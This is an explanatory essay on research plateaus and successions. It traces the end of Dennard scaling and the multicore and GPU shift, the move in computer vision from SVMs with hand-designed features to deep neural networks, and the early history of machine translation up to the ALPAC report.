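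The supply voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on when the voltage passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, the transistor slows down. If they lower the threshold too, much more current leaks through transistors that should be off. According to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), engineers struggled to get below about one volt, and the insulating layer leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

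With V fixed, each transistor uses (C/k) × V² × kf = CV²f, the same power as before, but k² times as many fit on the chip. At k = 1.4, the power per unit area almost doubles, so a 100-watt chip would use about 200 watts after one generation and about 400 after two. If engineers also stop raising the frequency, power per unit area still grows by a factor of k, or 40 per cent a generation, so holding the clock speed down only postponed the heat problem.

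Writers disagree about when Dennard scaling ended. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, date it to 2004 or 2005, while the 2026 article dates it to 2007, when clock speeds had stopped rising and manufacturers redesigned the insulating layer. Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019), in *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, thought it was still too early to declare the rule dead. They found that graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first made to draw images for games, had used between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimetre in most generations. But designers choose a chip's frequency partly to stay within what a fan can cool. Steady power per unit area shows that they stayed within the cooling limit, but it is little evidence of whether shrinking transistors still allowed higher speeds without more power per unit area.

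### Intel cancels Tejas

Intel, the world's largest chipmaker, had designed the Pentium 4 for very high clock speeds. In May 2004 it cancelled the next version, Tejas, and a related server chip, Jayhawk, to release chips with two processors, or cores, sooner (Burt, *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon*, 2004).

CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* put Tejas's power needs at around 100 watts. Paul Otellini, Intel's president, told reporters that heat had forced the change: "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W." A company spokesman had earlier denied to IT World Canada that engineering difficulties were responsible, and said that dual-core chips made more business sense. Otellini's account is more convincing because it fits the reported power figures and a New York Times report, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors*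 (2004), that Intel had publicly admitted hitting a "thermal wall".

Intel disbanded one of its most advanced design groups, according to the Times, but *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* reported that the engineers on both cancelled chips already had new assignments. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* says the new plan brought dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months. Otellini expected more than half of new PCs to have multicore chips in 2006.

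That October Intel also dropped a faster version of the existing Pentium 4, leaving a 3.8-gigahertz model as its fastest. Gruener notes in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold in the 25 years since Intel's 5-megahertz chip of 1979. That is about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, chips would have passed 700 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year reached only about 6 gigahertz.

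Intel was not in financial trouble when it changed course. In September 2004, Otellini told developers that he expected record worldwide microprocessor sales that year and that Moore's law was "alive and well" (*Keynote Transcript*, 2004). Intel's next manufacturing process was also on schedule. Neither the makers of Lisp machines in 1987 nor the perceptron researchers of 1965 had a comparable source of money while they looked for another approach.

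### What a second core can and cannot do

Slowing a processor by 20 per cent may allow it to run at a voltage 20 per cent lower. Since power is proportional to frequency times the square of voltage, it falls to 0.8³, or about half, of its original level. Two of the slower cores then use about as much power as one fast core, and together do 1.6 times as much work.

They only do so if the program can divide its work between them. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, N cores speed the program up by

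1/(s + (1 − s)/N),

a formula known as Amdahl's law. When s is 10 per cent, two cores make the program 1.8 times as fast and 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast, but even a million cores cannot make it ten times as fast. A program that nobody has divided up at all runs on one core and gains nothing. For decades, software had become faster whenever its owner bought a new computer. Now programmers had to rewrite it, and many programs did not divide well.

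### Grants for parallel computing

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, met for nearly two years to discuss the change, and in December 2006 published *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*. The industry planned to double the number of cores every generation while keeping old software working. The researchers expected this to succeed up to about eight cores and then give diminishing returns, so they recommended aiming for thousands of simple cores on a chip instead.

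*The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* described a "brick wall" of three obstacles. Chips ran too hot, memory was too slow to keep up with them, and designers had nearly run out of ways to make one processor carry out several instructions at once. Between 1986 and 2002, the speed of a single processor had doubled every 18 months. The paper estimated that by 2006 processors were a third as fast as they would have been had that trend continued, and that the next doubling might take five years.

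Programming chips with so many cores was an unsolved problem. In 2008 David Patterson, who co-wrote the report, asked an audience of supercomputing specialists whether a 64-core laptop would do more ordinary laptop work than a 32-core one. According to Berkeley Lab, he said, "We'd all bet against that." The whole industry was nonetheless counting on it. Computer scientists had tried for decades to make parallel programming easy, with little success.

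The grants were small for a problem of this size. In March 2008 Intel and Microsoft promised $20 million over five years, or $4 million a year, for parallel computing centres at Berkeley and the University of Illinois. Thompson and Spanuth put Intel's spending on research and new factories at $183 billion over a later decade, which is more than 4,000 times as much per year as the two companies' grants.

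DARPA spent more, though not always because of the plateau. In November 2006 it awarded Cray and IBM about $494 million between them to develop supercomputers that were easier to program. That programme dated from 2002, before Intel changed course. In 2010 DARPA gave a team led by the GPU maker Nvidia $25 million for research towards much faster supercomputers. The NSF supported university groups, and in 2013 made the first awards in its Exploiting Parallelism and Scalability programme. These programmes trained people and produced useful tools, but companies paid for most of the shift out of their product budgets.

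### Graphics chips find other work

GPUs already had many simple cores because they were designed for graphics, where the colours of millions of pixels can be calculated largely independently. In a typical comparison by Thompson and Spanuth, a GPU runs at about a third of the frequency of a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, but performs about 100 times as many calculations per cycle. It can therefore do roughly 33 times as much arithmetic in the same time when the work splits into independent parts. However, data takes at least six times as many cycles to reach a GPU from memory, so GPUs perform poorly on programs whose next data request cannot be predicted.

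Until 2007, scientists who wanted to use this power usually had to present their calculations as if they were graphics. That year Nvidia released CUDA, which let them program its GPUs in a version of C. The company's research spending rose from about $550 million in its 2007 financial year to about $860 million in 2009, but its accounts did not separate CUDA from graphics. eWeek's *Intel Shelves 'Larrabee' Graphics Chip* describes Nvidia and its rival AMD as pushing aggressively into scientific computing by late 2009. Gamers and scientists had paid for the hardware before AI researchers needed it on any scale. CUDA was about five years old when a deep network trained on GPUs won the image-recognition contest of 2012.

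Intel did not manage to follow the shift to GPUs. In 2009 it shelved Larrabee, its attempt at a graphics chip with many cores. In January 2025 it cancelled Falcon Shores, a GPU for data centres, as Meyer reported in *Intel's AI dreams slip further out of reach* (2025). Intel had taken months to move its engineers from chips with one fast core to chips with several, because the new chips used much the same designs and ran the same software. GPUs needed different software and had different customers, and Intel's skill in making CPUs was of limited help.

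### The dark silicon forecast

The remaining 40 per cent soon became a problem for multicore chips. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) asked whether processors in 2024 would be 32 times as fast as those of 2008, as five doublings would imply. Dark silicon is the part of a chip that must stay switched off because the chip would overheat if everything ran at once.

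The researchers used data on 152 real processors to work out how much power and area a core of a given speed needs. They then applied forecasts of how much transistors would improve as they shrank, and estimated the effect on 12 test programs in which between 75 and 99.99 per cent of the work could run in parallel. For each generation of transistors, they added cores until the chip reached 125 watts or 111 square millimetres, or until more cores no longer helped enough, and chose the best design.

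On the study's cautious assumptions, each new generation cuts the power each core needs by 23 per cent but fits twice as many cores on the chip, so running them all takes 2 × 0.77 = 1.54 times as much power. The industry's official forecast was more hopeful, with a 35 per cent cut per core, but total power still rises by 30 per cent. Since the limit stays at 125 watts, more of the chip has to stay dark with each generation. On the official forecast, the dark share was 21 per cent at the 22-nanometre generation and more than half at 8 nanometres.

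Under the official forecast, the test programs could reach an average speedup of 7.9 by 2024, or about 16 per cent a year. Under the cautious forecast, they could reach 3.7 by 2018, or 14 per cent a year. The study calls the shortfall "a nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the difference between the target speedup of 32 and the forecast of 7.9. The target is about four times the forecast.

Neither better software nor more power alone would have closed the gap. Even if programmers made 99 per cent of the work parallel, most of the programs would run only about 15 times as fast. Eight of the 12 programs sped up by no more than a factor of ten even when the chip's power supply was almost unlimited. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues warned that the multicore era might last only nine years, and that Moore's law might end within three to five years because nobody would pay for transistors they could not switch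 on.

GPU-like chips did even worse than CPU-like ones in the model, with an average speedup of only 2.7 on the official forecast. That seems hard to reconcile with the later success of GPUs, but the 12 test programs were general-purpose. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried ray tracing, a graphics task, the best design for 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores and left only 8 per cent of the chip dark. Training a neural network is more like ray tracing than like most of the 12 programs, since it consists mainly of multiplications that can run in parallel. The study may well have been right about ordinary software, but it left out the possibility that a task suited to thousands of cores might become important enough to justify the cost of the transistors.

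According to Sun and colleagues, the amount of arithmetic GPUs could do per watt doubled every three to four years up to 2019. That is 19 to 26 per cent a year, somewhat better than the 16 per cent in the dark silicon study's more hopeful case. However, their figure is a theoretical maximum, and real programs rarely keep a whole GPU busy.

### When special chips began to pay

Specialised chips became a better investment once CPUs improved more slowly. Thompson and Spanuth put CPU improvement at 48 per cent a year during the best period of Moore's law and 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. Over ten years, CPUs become 50 times as fast at the first rate but only about twice as fast at the second. A specialised chip that starts ten times as fast as a CPU therefore keeps its lead for about six years at the first rate and 30 years at the second.

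Special chips have high fixed costs. Designing and producing one with the latest technology cost about $80 million in 2018, and the buyers have to share that cost. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a project would need to sell or use before specialising became worthwhile:

| Speed advantage over a CPU | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
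|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Both columns assume that special chips and CPUs have access to the same manufacturing technology, so the difference comes entirely from the slower improvement of CPUs. A plateau in the old approach can make an alternative worth funding even if the alternative has not improved.

Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba were among the first large technology companies to invest in their own specialised chips. By 2018 the new machines on the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers got more of their performance from specialised processors than from CPUs.

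### Speed, transistors and research effort

Clock speed, which had risen for 25 years, almost stopped rising. Designers still found some ways to do more in each cycle, so the speed of a single processor on one task kept rising, but more slowly than before.

Sun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 CPUs and GPUs released since 2000 and found that the number of transistors on a chip was still rising exponentially in 2019, although Intel had stopped publishing figures several years earlier. The number rose partly because transistors shrank, but the largest GPUs had also grown in area, and the power of the top models had risen from about 150 watts to 300.

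The same methods continued into 2025. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, ten times as many as its 2017 V100, close to a doubling every two years. But Blackwell joins two large pieces of silicon in one package and draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 300 for the V100. Manufacturers have also kept naming their processes as if transistors were shrinking at the old pace. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* says that shrinking slowed from about 2014 and that the names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip.

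*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that semiconductor research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. It measures effort as the number of researchers that the industry's research spending could have hired, dividing the spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years over this period, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the pace of Moore's law in 2014 as in 1971.

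The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues got 8 when they weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, and 26 under a broader definition. Intel's spending alone gives 347, but this is misleading because Intel was tiny in 1971, with only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. All the estimates imply that output per researcher fell. If Moore's law was already slowing by 2014, the true fall was larger still.

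The end of Dennard scaling explains only part of this increase, since the series starts more than 30 years before Tejas. *Economics after Moore's Law* interprets the estimates of Bloom and colleagues as an eightfold rise in research effort between 1995 and 2015, or about 11 per cent a year, compared with 7 per cent over the whole period. Growth in effort may therefore have sped up before clock speeds plateaued and continued afterwards. Demand for better chips was inelastic over these decades, because a chipmaker that fell a generation behind lost its customers.

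Total investment grew, but it came from fewer companies because many chipmakers could not keep paying for new factories. A new leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion in 2017, according to Thompson and Spanuth, and the cost had risen 11 per cent a year for 25 years while the market grew about 5 per cent a year. The number of companies with such a factory fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four by the mid-2010s, and one of the four, GlobalFoundries, then gave up on the next generation.

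Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, if the trends of the time continued, only one manufacturer could survive at the leading edge by some date between 2026 and 2032. They presented this as proof that the trends could not continue, and expected new generations of chips to arrive much more slowly. In 2025 TSMC, Samsung and Intel were all still competing. Thompson and Spanuth also cite a prediction by the research company Gartner that manufacturers would make 5-nanometre chips at scale by 2026, but TSMC was already doing so in 2020. Smartphones, and later AI, brought in more money for advanced chips than a forecast based on the slow growth of the PC market would suggest.

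### Who fell behind

*The Economic Impact of Moore's Law* (2023), a summary of research at MIT, reports that companies whose software did not suit multicore chips gained much less from later improvements in chips than companies whose software did. The comparison is useful because Intel's change of plan surprised companies, so they had not chosen their software with it in mind. However, the comparison measures business productivity and does not directly measure research.

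Thompson and Spanuth also expect some users to miss out on specialised chips. Databases are a large market, but their calculations are poorly suited to specialised hardware. Scientists with rare or fast-changing calculations may need too few chips to justify designing one. Thousands of small users might together need enough chips but have no practical way to order jointly, although cloud companies can help by buying specialised chips and renting them out.

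Consumers reacted by keeping their machines longer. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing PCs every five to six years instead of every four. Americans kept their smartphones for 31 months on average in 2018, up from 23 months in 2014. Slower replacement left CPU makers with less money for improving their chips, and Thompson and Spanuth believe this cycle will keep slowing general-purpose computing.

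### A new paradigm or a new product plan

One can object that none of this was a change of paradigm. Intel kept making silicon chips in the same kind of factory and selling them to the same customers, and old programs still ran on the new processors. On this view, an established industry changed its product plans in 2004, and it is unsurprising that it continued to attract investment.

The objection is right about manufacturing. Silicon transistors had no successor, and most of the research that Bloom and colleagues counted went into improving them. The move from one core to several also looks more like an adjustment than a new paradigm. The Berkeley researchers described it as a retreat from harder problems, and it gave good returns for only a few years.

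The later move to GPUs and other special chips fits the definition of a succession much better. It required new programming methods, favoured different tasks and made a different company the leader. It also took longer. Special chips passed CPUs in new supercomputers 14 years after Intel cancelled Tejas, and Nvidia passed Intel in market value two years later, in 2020. The lag did not produce a lull, because chipmakers could earn money from multicore CPUs in the meantime and the transistors that CPUs could no longer use well were available for other uses.

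## Support vector machines and hand-designed features in computer vision, 1995 to 2016

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two GPUs designed for games to train a neural network that won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Until then, most computer vision researchers had hand-designed the measurements, or features, that their programs took from an image. They passed these features to a support vector machine (SVM), a method that had displaced neural networks in the late 1990s. By 2014 almost every team in the contest used neural networks. Progress on at least one important task had slowed before the switch, but few researchers were looking for a replacement for SVMs and hand-designed features.

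### How a support vector machine works

Suppose each training example is a point x with a label y of +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes w · x + b, a weighted sum of the point's coordinates plus a constant, and predicts the label from its sign. The perceptron rule stops at the first weights that separate the two groups, even if the boundary almost touches one of them. An SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin, the empty strip on either side.

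If the scale of w is set so that the nearest points on each side give exactly +1 and −1, the margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The widest margin therefore has the smallest ‖w‖, and the training problem is to

minimise ½‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

With one example at (1, 1) labelled −1 and another at (3, 3) labelled +1, the solution is w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = −2. The margin is about 2.8, the full distance between the two points. Adding a third example at (5, 5) labelled +1 doesn't change the solution, which depends only on the support vectors, the points at the edge of the margin. Real groups often overlap, so the version that Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik of Bell Laboratories published in 1995 allows some examples to fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty for each.

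A straight boundary still cannot compute exclusive-or, the function that the single-layer perceptron could not compute, unless each point has a third coordinate, x₁x₂. The weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 0 when the two binary inputs match and 1 when they differ. The new coordinate acts as a hidden unit that switches on only when both inputs are on and needs no training.

Adding coordinates soon requires a lot of computation. An image from the Mark I perceptron's 400 sensors has 80,200 distinct products of two sensor values. But SVM training only needs the dot product of each pair of examples, and for two examples x and z, (x · z)² equals the dot product of their lists of 80,200 products. The computer can therefore multiply and add 400 pairs of numbers and square the result, without calculating the 80,200 coordinates. A function that replaces the dot product in this way is called a kernel.

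### Why researchers preferred it

SVM training is a convex problem, so if no small change improves a solution, it is the best one possible. Two researchers with the same data and settings therefore get the same classifier. Back-propagation, by contrast, can reach different solutions depending on the starting weights. Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, recalled in Communications of the ACM that as late as 2012, vision researchers still asked why anyone should trust the solution it reached.

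Vapnik's theory also linked a classifier's performance on new data to the width of its margin, regardless of the number of coordinates. This reassured people with few training examples, including most vision researchers. Caltech 101, a standard dataset of the time, commonly provided 15 to 30 training images per category (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). A neural network could hardly learn what a chair looks like from 30 pictures, but an SVM could do reasonably well if someone had already chosen informative features.

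The most popular features, SIFT and HOG, recorded the directions of edges. A program divided part of an image into small blocks and measured how strongly the brightness changed in each direction within each block. These measurements changed little when the lighting changed. To classify whole images, programs often grouped similar patches into a vocabulary of a few thousand "visual words", counted how often each word appeared in an image, and gave the counts to an SVM.

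The SVM's advantages were smaller on large collections. An SVM with a kernel compares training examples in pairs, and the number of possible pairs rises from about 50 million for 10,000 examples to 720 billion for 1.2 million. The leading SVM entries in the large contests after 2010 mostly used linear SVMs, which avoid these comparisons but lose the benefit of the kernel, and relied on better hand-designed features to compensate.

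### Neural networks out of favour

Neural networks regained popularity in the late 1980s, and some of the resulting products lasted. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that NCR built a digit-reading network from Bell Laboratories into its cheque-reading machines in 1996. The network's creators included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Vapnik worked at the same laboratories, so neural networks and support vector machines competed within one organisation.

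Networks with many layers were disappointing. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new introduction, that such networks were very hard to train, and that many researchers wrongly concluded that training them from random starting weights was too difficult.

Malik remembered a joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title reduced its chance of acceptance at NIPS (now NeurIPS), which had begun as a meeting about neural networks. Around 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators. According to Krizhevsky and his colleagues, the stated reason was that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. These recollections agree, although they come from people on opposite sides of the argument.

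The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together researchers from different universities, was the best-known funder of neural networks in these years. CIFAR's *40 years* lists Geoffrey Hinton in the first cohort of its first programme, on AI and robotics, which began in 1983. In 2004 Hinton, by then at Toronto, founded the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme, whose members included LeCun and Bengio (see Farrow (2019), *Turing Award honours CIFAR’s ‘pioneers of AI’*, for CIFAR's account). CIFAR's programmes run for five years, and most are renewed at least once (Research Money, *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*). The money comes mainly from the Canadian federal and provincial governments.

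The programme was small. As a rough guide, *AI in Canada*, an unsigned history, puts its budget at about C$1 million a year. At that rate it would have received about C$8 million by 2012, less than DARPA had approved for one year of its neural network programme in the late 1980s. Even in 2020, when deep learning was famous and the programme had a new name, CIFAR (2020) reported only 26 fellows besides its two directors.

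CIFAR's money probably mattered more for keeping the remaining neural network researchers in touch than for the methods they worked on. Malik writes that they put much of their effort into learning from unlabelled data, with little success on the tests that computer vision researchers cared about. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 learned from labelled photographs by back-propagation, a method that was then 26 years old.

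### Whether computer vision was stuck

The strongest evidence of a plateau comes from PASCAL VOC, an annual contest held from 2005 to 2012. In its detection task, a program had to draw a box around every object of 20 kinds, such as cars, cats and sofas. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a program misses objects or reports ones that are not there.

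Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, wrote that detection scores had "plateaued" and that people generally acknowledged slow progress between 2010 and 2012. According to an early version of the paper, the winners of 2010 and 2011 combined several types of features, which raised scores by at most 10 per cent, and each additional type helped less. The 2012 systems did no better than those of 2011.

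Girshick and his colleagues were introducing a replacement for these systems, so they had a reason to stress the slowdown, but their own figures show some later progress. On the 2010 test images, a popular model built from HOG features scored 33.4, while the system at the top of the leaderboard when they published scored 40.4. On other tasks in the contest between 2009 and 2012, the best score for deciding whether an image contained a given kind of object rose for all 20 kinds, and accuracy at outlining objects pixel by pixel rose every year. Some of those gains may have come from the training set, which more than doubled in size between 2008 and 2012.

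ImageNet, a much larger contest that began in 2010, provides a second measure. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and the top-5 error was the percentage of photographs for which the correct category was not among a program's five best guesses. The best entry with hand-designed features had a top-5 error of 28.2 per cent in 2010, 25.8 in 2011 and 26.2 in 2012. The organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, so small changes between years mean little, but there was clearly no large improvement from 2011 to 2012.

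Some teams were still improving quickly. A laboratory at the University of Tokyo cut its error from 44.6 per cent to 36.0 and then to 26.2, the best result among the hand-designed entries in 2012. It had caught up with the leaders but had not beaten the previous year's best result. Two years of results are weak evidence for a plateau, although one would expect this pattern near the limit of a method.

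Researchers in the wider field did not feel stuck. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, tracked words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of the preprint server arXiv from 1993 to November 2018. Words such as "logic" and "rule" became rarer, while "data" and "performance" became more common, as researchers turned from hand-written knowledge to machine learning. Attendance at AI conferences had also recovered by the early 2010s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that in 2011 people in the field would have laughed at the idea that AI would soon be on front pages, which suggests they had modest expectations more than a sense of crisis.

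Vision researchers did not see neural networks as the way forward either. Malik considered himself a sceptic and told Hinton that researchers would need to see results on the real-world images they already used.

### The Toronto network

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton produced those results at the 2012 ImageNet contest. Their network, later known as AlexNet, had a top-5 error of 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. A version trained with extra images reached 15.3 per cent. Hao describes a lead of more than 10 percentage points, which is based on that version. Without the extra images, the lead was 9.8 points.

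The network had eight layers of adjustable weights. The first five were convolutional, meaning each applied the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, so a detector for a vertical edge works wherever the edge appears. The first layer had 96 of these sets, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, and so needed only about 35,000 weights. Connecting every value in the image to a layer of 4,096 neurons would have taken more than 600 million.

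Three further measures made training practical:

- The neurons did not use the S-shaped curve of the 1980s, which is nearly flat at both ends, so that corrections there become tiny. They output the larger of 0 and their input, which made training several times faster.
- The program cut many slightly different patches from each photograph and also used their mirror images. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar.
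- In two layers, the program switched off each neuron with a probability of one half at every training step, a technique called dropout. No neuron could then depend on particular others.

The last two measures dealt with overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. This was a real danger because the network had 60 million weights, while the labels on its 1.2 million training images supplied about 12 million bits of information (about 10 bits for each choice among 1,000 labels). By the standards that had made SVMs popular, the network was far too large for its data. About five years later, Malik wrote that fears of overfitting had been "overblown".

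Training AlexNet took five to six days on two gaming GPUs with 3 gigabytes of memory each, which a university laboratory could easily afford. A University of Amsterdam team had already used a GPU to train the SVM that won ImageNet's 2011 task of locating objects, so GPUs alone do not explain AlexNet's win in 2012.

### From photographs to objects

Researchers at the contest's 2012 workshop were impressed but argued about whether the result would apply to other problems. Classifying photographs is easier than finding every object in them, and the PASCAL VOC training set seemed far too small to train a large network.

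Girshick, Malik and two colleagues at Berkeley tested this with a system called R-CNN. It used an existing method to pick out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object. It stretched each region to a standard size and passed it through a network like Toronto's, which produced 4,096 numbers. A linear SVM for each kind of object then scored those numbers. To make up for the shortage of data, the team first trained the network on ImageNet's photographs and then adjusted it on the PASCAL images. The adjustment added 8 points to the score.

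The early version of R-CNN scored 43.5 on the 2010 test images, and a later version scored 53.7. An Amsterdam system that picked regions the same way, but used hand-designed features and a more elaborate SVM, scored 35.1. Since R-CNN also used an SVM to classify regions, the comparison suggests that hand-designed features had limited detection more than the classifier had.

### How quickly people switched

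The records of the ImageNet contest show the change year by year:

| Year | Teams | Winning top-5 error (%) | Winner | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2 | NEC and two universities | Hand-designed features, SVM |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8 | Xerox | Hand-designed features, SVM |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4 | University of Toronto | Neural network |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7 | Clarifai | Neural network |
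| 2014 | 36 | 6.7 | Google | Neural network |

In 2012, Toronto's was the only leading entry based on a neural network. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries used one in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. Participation had been low in 2011 and 2012, so the result also attracted people who had not been competing. The error fell to 3.57 per cent in 2015 and 2.25 per cent in 2017, the contest's last year, compared with about 5 per cent for a trained person (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

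Teams in a contest probably switch sooner than other researchers, because they can see immediately that they have lost. In 2013 the best-paper prize at a leading vision conference still went to a method based on hand-designed features, which could search for 100,000 kinds of object on one computer. Girshick and colleagues compared it with R-CNN on a search for about 10,000 kinds. The prize-winning method took five minutes per image and scored about 16 on an older PASCAL test. Girshick and colleagues calculated that R-CNN would take about a minute and score 59.

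Research outside vision moved to neural networks more gradually. Hao counted the share of abstracts that mentioned each of five methods, including neural networks, Bayesian networks and SVMs. The methods competed through the 1990s and 2000s, and neural networks dominated after 2012. The count covers only a fraction of published work, and an abstract may mention a method only to criticise it. Citations of the Toronto paper also show how widely neural networks spread. Malik reports 10,245 citations in less than five years, and Haigh reports more than 150,000 by 2024.

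The count in Hao's article showed no clear winner in the 1990s or 2000s, so the article oversimplifies when it describes a different technique dominating each decade. It also suggests, based on this pattern, that deep learning might lose its dominance in the 2020s. That has not happened so far, because transformers are neural networks.

Attendance at the large AI conferences rose less sharply than the number of ImageNet teams, growing by about 18 per cent a year between 2011 and 2019, according to AI Impacts' figures.

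Companies responded within months. Only three, IBM, NEC and Xerox, had entered the ImageNet competition between 2010 and 2012. By 2014 the entrants included Google, Microsoft, Adobe, Samsung and Lenovo. In March 2013 Google bought a company that Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had set up, and that December Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company known for programs that learned to play games, for a reported $400 million or more. The Chinese search company Baidu hired Andrew Ng of Stanford the same year. Sutskever left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI. In 2016 Intel, which was trying to catch up in AI chips, bought the start-up Nervana.

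Large public grants came later. In 2016 a Canadian federal fund awarded the Université de Montréal about C$94 million over seven years for data science and deep learning, or about C$13 million a year. That was about 13 times the rough estimate for CIFAR's whole programme. In 2017 the federal government announced a national AI strategy worth C$125 million, and Facebook promised $7 million to Canadian institutions, according to Computer Graphics World's *Facebook Announces Major AI Commitment to CIFAR*.

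### What had to exist before the money

The Toronto network depended on labelled photographs, GPUs and people who knew how to train neural networks. Almost none of the money that funded the photographs and GPUs had been meant for neural networks.

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, wanted an image collection that covered most of the things people have names for. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor warned her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. Other researchers doubted that existing programs would benefit from so much data. The project was possible because people had uploaded enormous numbers of photographs to sites such as Flickr and Li's team could pay online workers to label them. ImageNet grew to about 14 million labelled images, compared with about 20,000 in the whole PASCAL VOC collection in 2010.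 Meanwhile, spending by gamers had funded the development of GPUs.

CIFAR and the universities that employed its fellows supported neural network researchers. More funding in 2004 might have hired more of them, but producing the same result much sooner would also have required paying for a collection like ImageNet. Nvidia's CUDA software was not released until 2007.

Investment sped up progress in image classification after 2012. Error on ImageNet fell from 16.4 per cent in 2012 to 6.7 per cent in 2014. The classification data did not change in that time, so the improvement came from better designs, more computing and more people working on the problem. Google's winning network of 2014 was only slightly ahead of one from the University of Oxford, which had an error of 7.3 per cent, so a university group could still compete without a large company's resources. In October 2014, Google bought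 a start-up founded by both members of the Oxford team and a colleague.

### A short lag after a long wait

If the plateau began in 2010, when detection scores started improving more slowly, the succession lag was the three or four years until neural networks took over the leading vision contest. If it began in 2013, when Girshick and his colleagues described it in print, the lag was close to zero, because their paper also presented the replacement. Neural network researchers waited about 15 years, from the late 1990s until 2012, for their approach to come back into favour.

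Computer vision research had no lull. Existing researchers could change methods without changing fields, since the problems, test images and conferences stayed the same and the Toronto team had published its GPU code. The Oxford group entered ImageNet in 2012 with hand-designed features and an SVM, and its error was 27.0 per cent. Two years later its leader, Andrew Zisserman, and his colleague Karen Simonyan cut that error by almost three-quarters with a neural network of up to 19 layers.

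## Speech recognition and machine translation: two plateaus in the same field, 1966 to 2017

Speech recognition and machine translation switched to neural networks almost as quickly as computer vision did, speech around 2012 and translation around 2016. Both had also plateaued in the 1960s and 1970s, but the next approach then took roughly ten years to become dominant in speech and 25 in translation. Since the tasks were the same, the difference in speed must come mainly from changes in the surrounding conditions.

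### The ALPAC report

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated simple Russian sentences into English. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) then funded machine translation for about ten years, mainly to read Soviet science. In October 1963 the NSF's director, acting for all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. The academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964, with John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, as chairman.

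The programs of the time looked up words in a dictionary and rearranged them by grammatical rules. They had great difficulty with words with several meanings. The Russian word *luk*, for example, can mean an onion or a bow. In a list of plants used in space experiments, two programs printed "onion/bow" and left the choice to the reader. Another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, concluded that a program would have to understand a text to translate it properly.

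The 1966 ALPAC report, *Language and Machines*, described tests in which people read translated physics papers. Readers of unedited machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing the output made it more readable but cost as much as ordinary translation. There was also no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one.

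ALPAC put government spending on machine translation at $19.8 million, with $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. In *ALPAC*, the historian John Hutchins (1996) thinks American research received $12 million to $13 million. The larger figure included computer equipment, a linguistics project in Pennsylvania and the committee's own costs.

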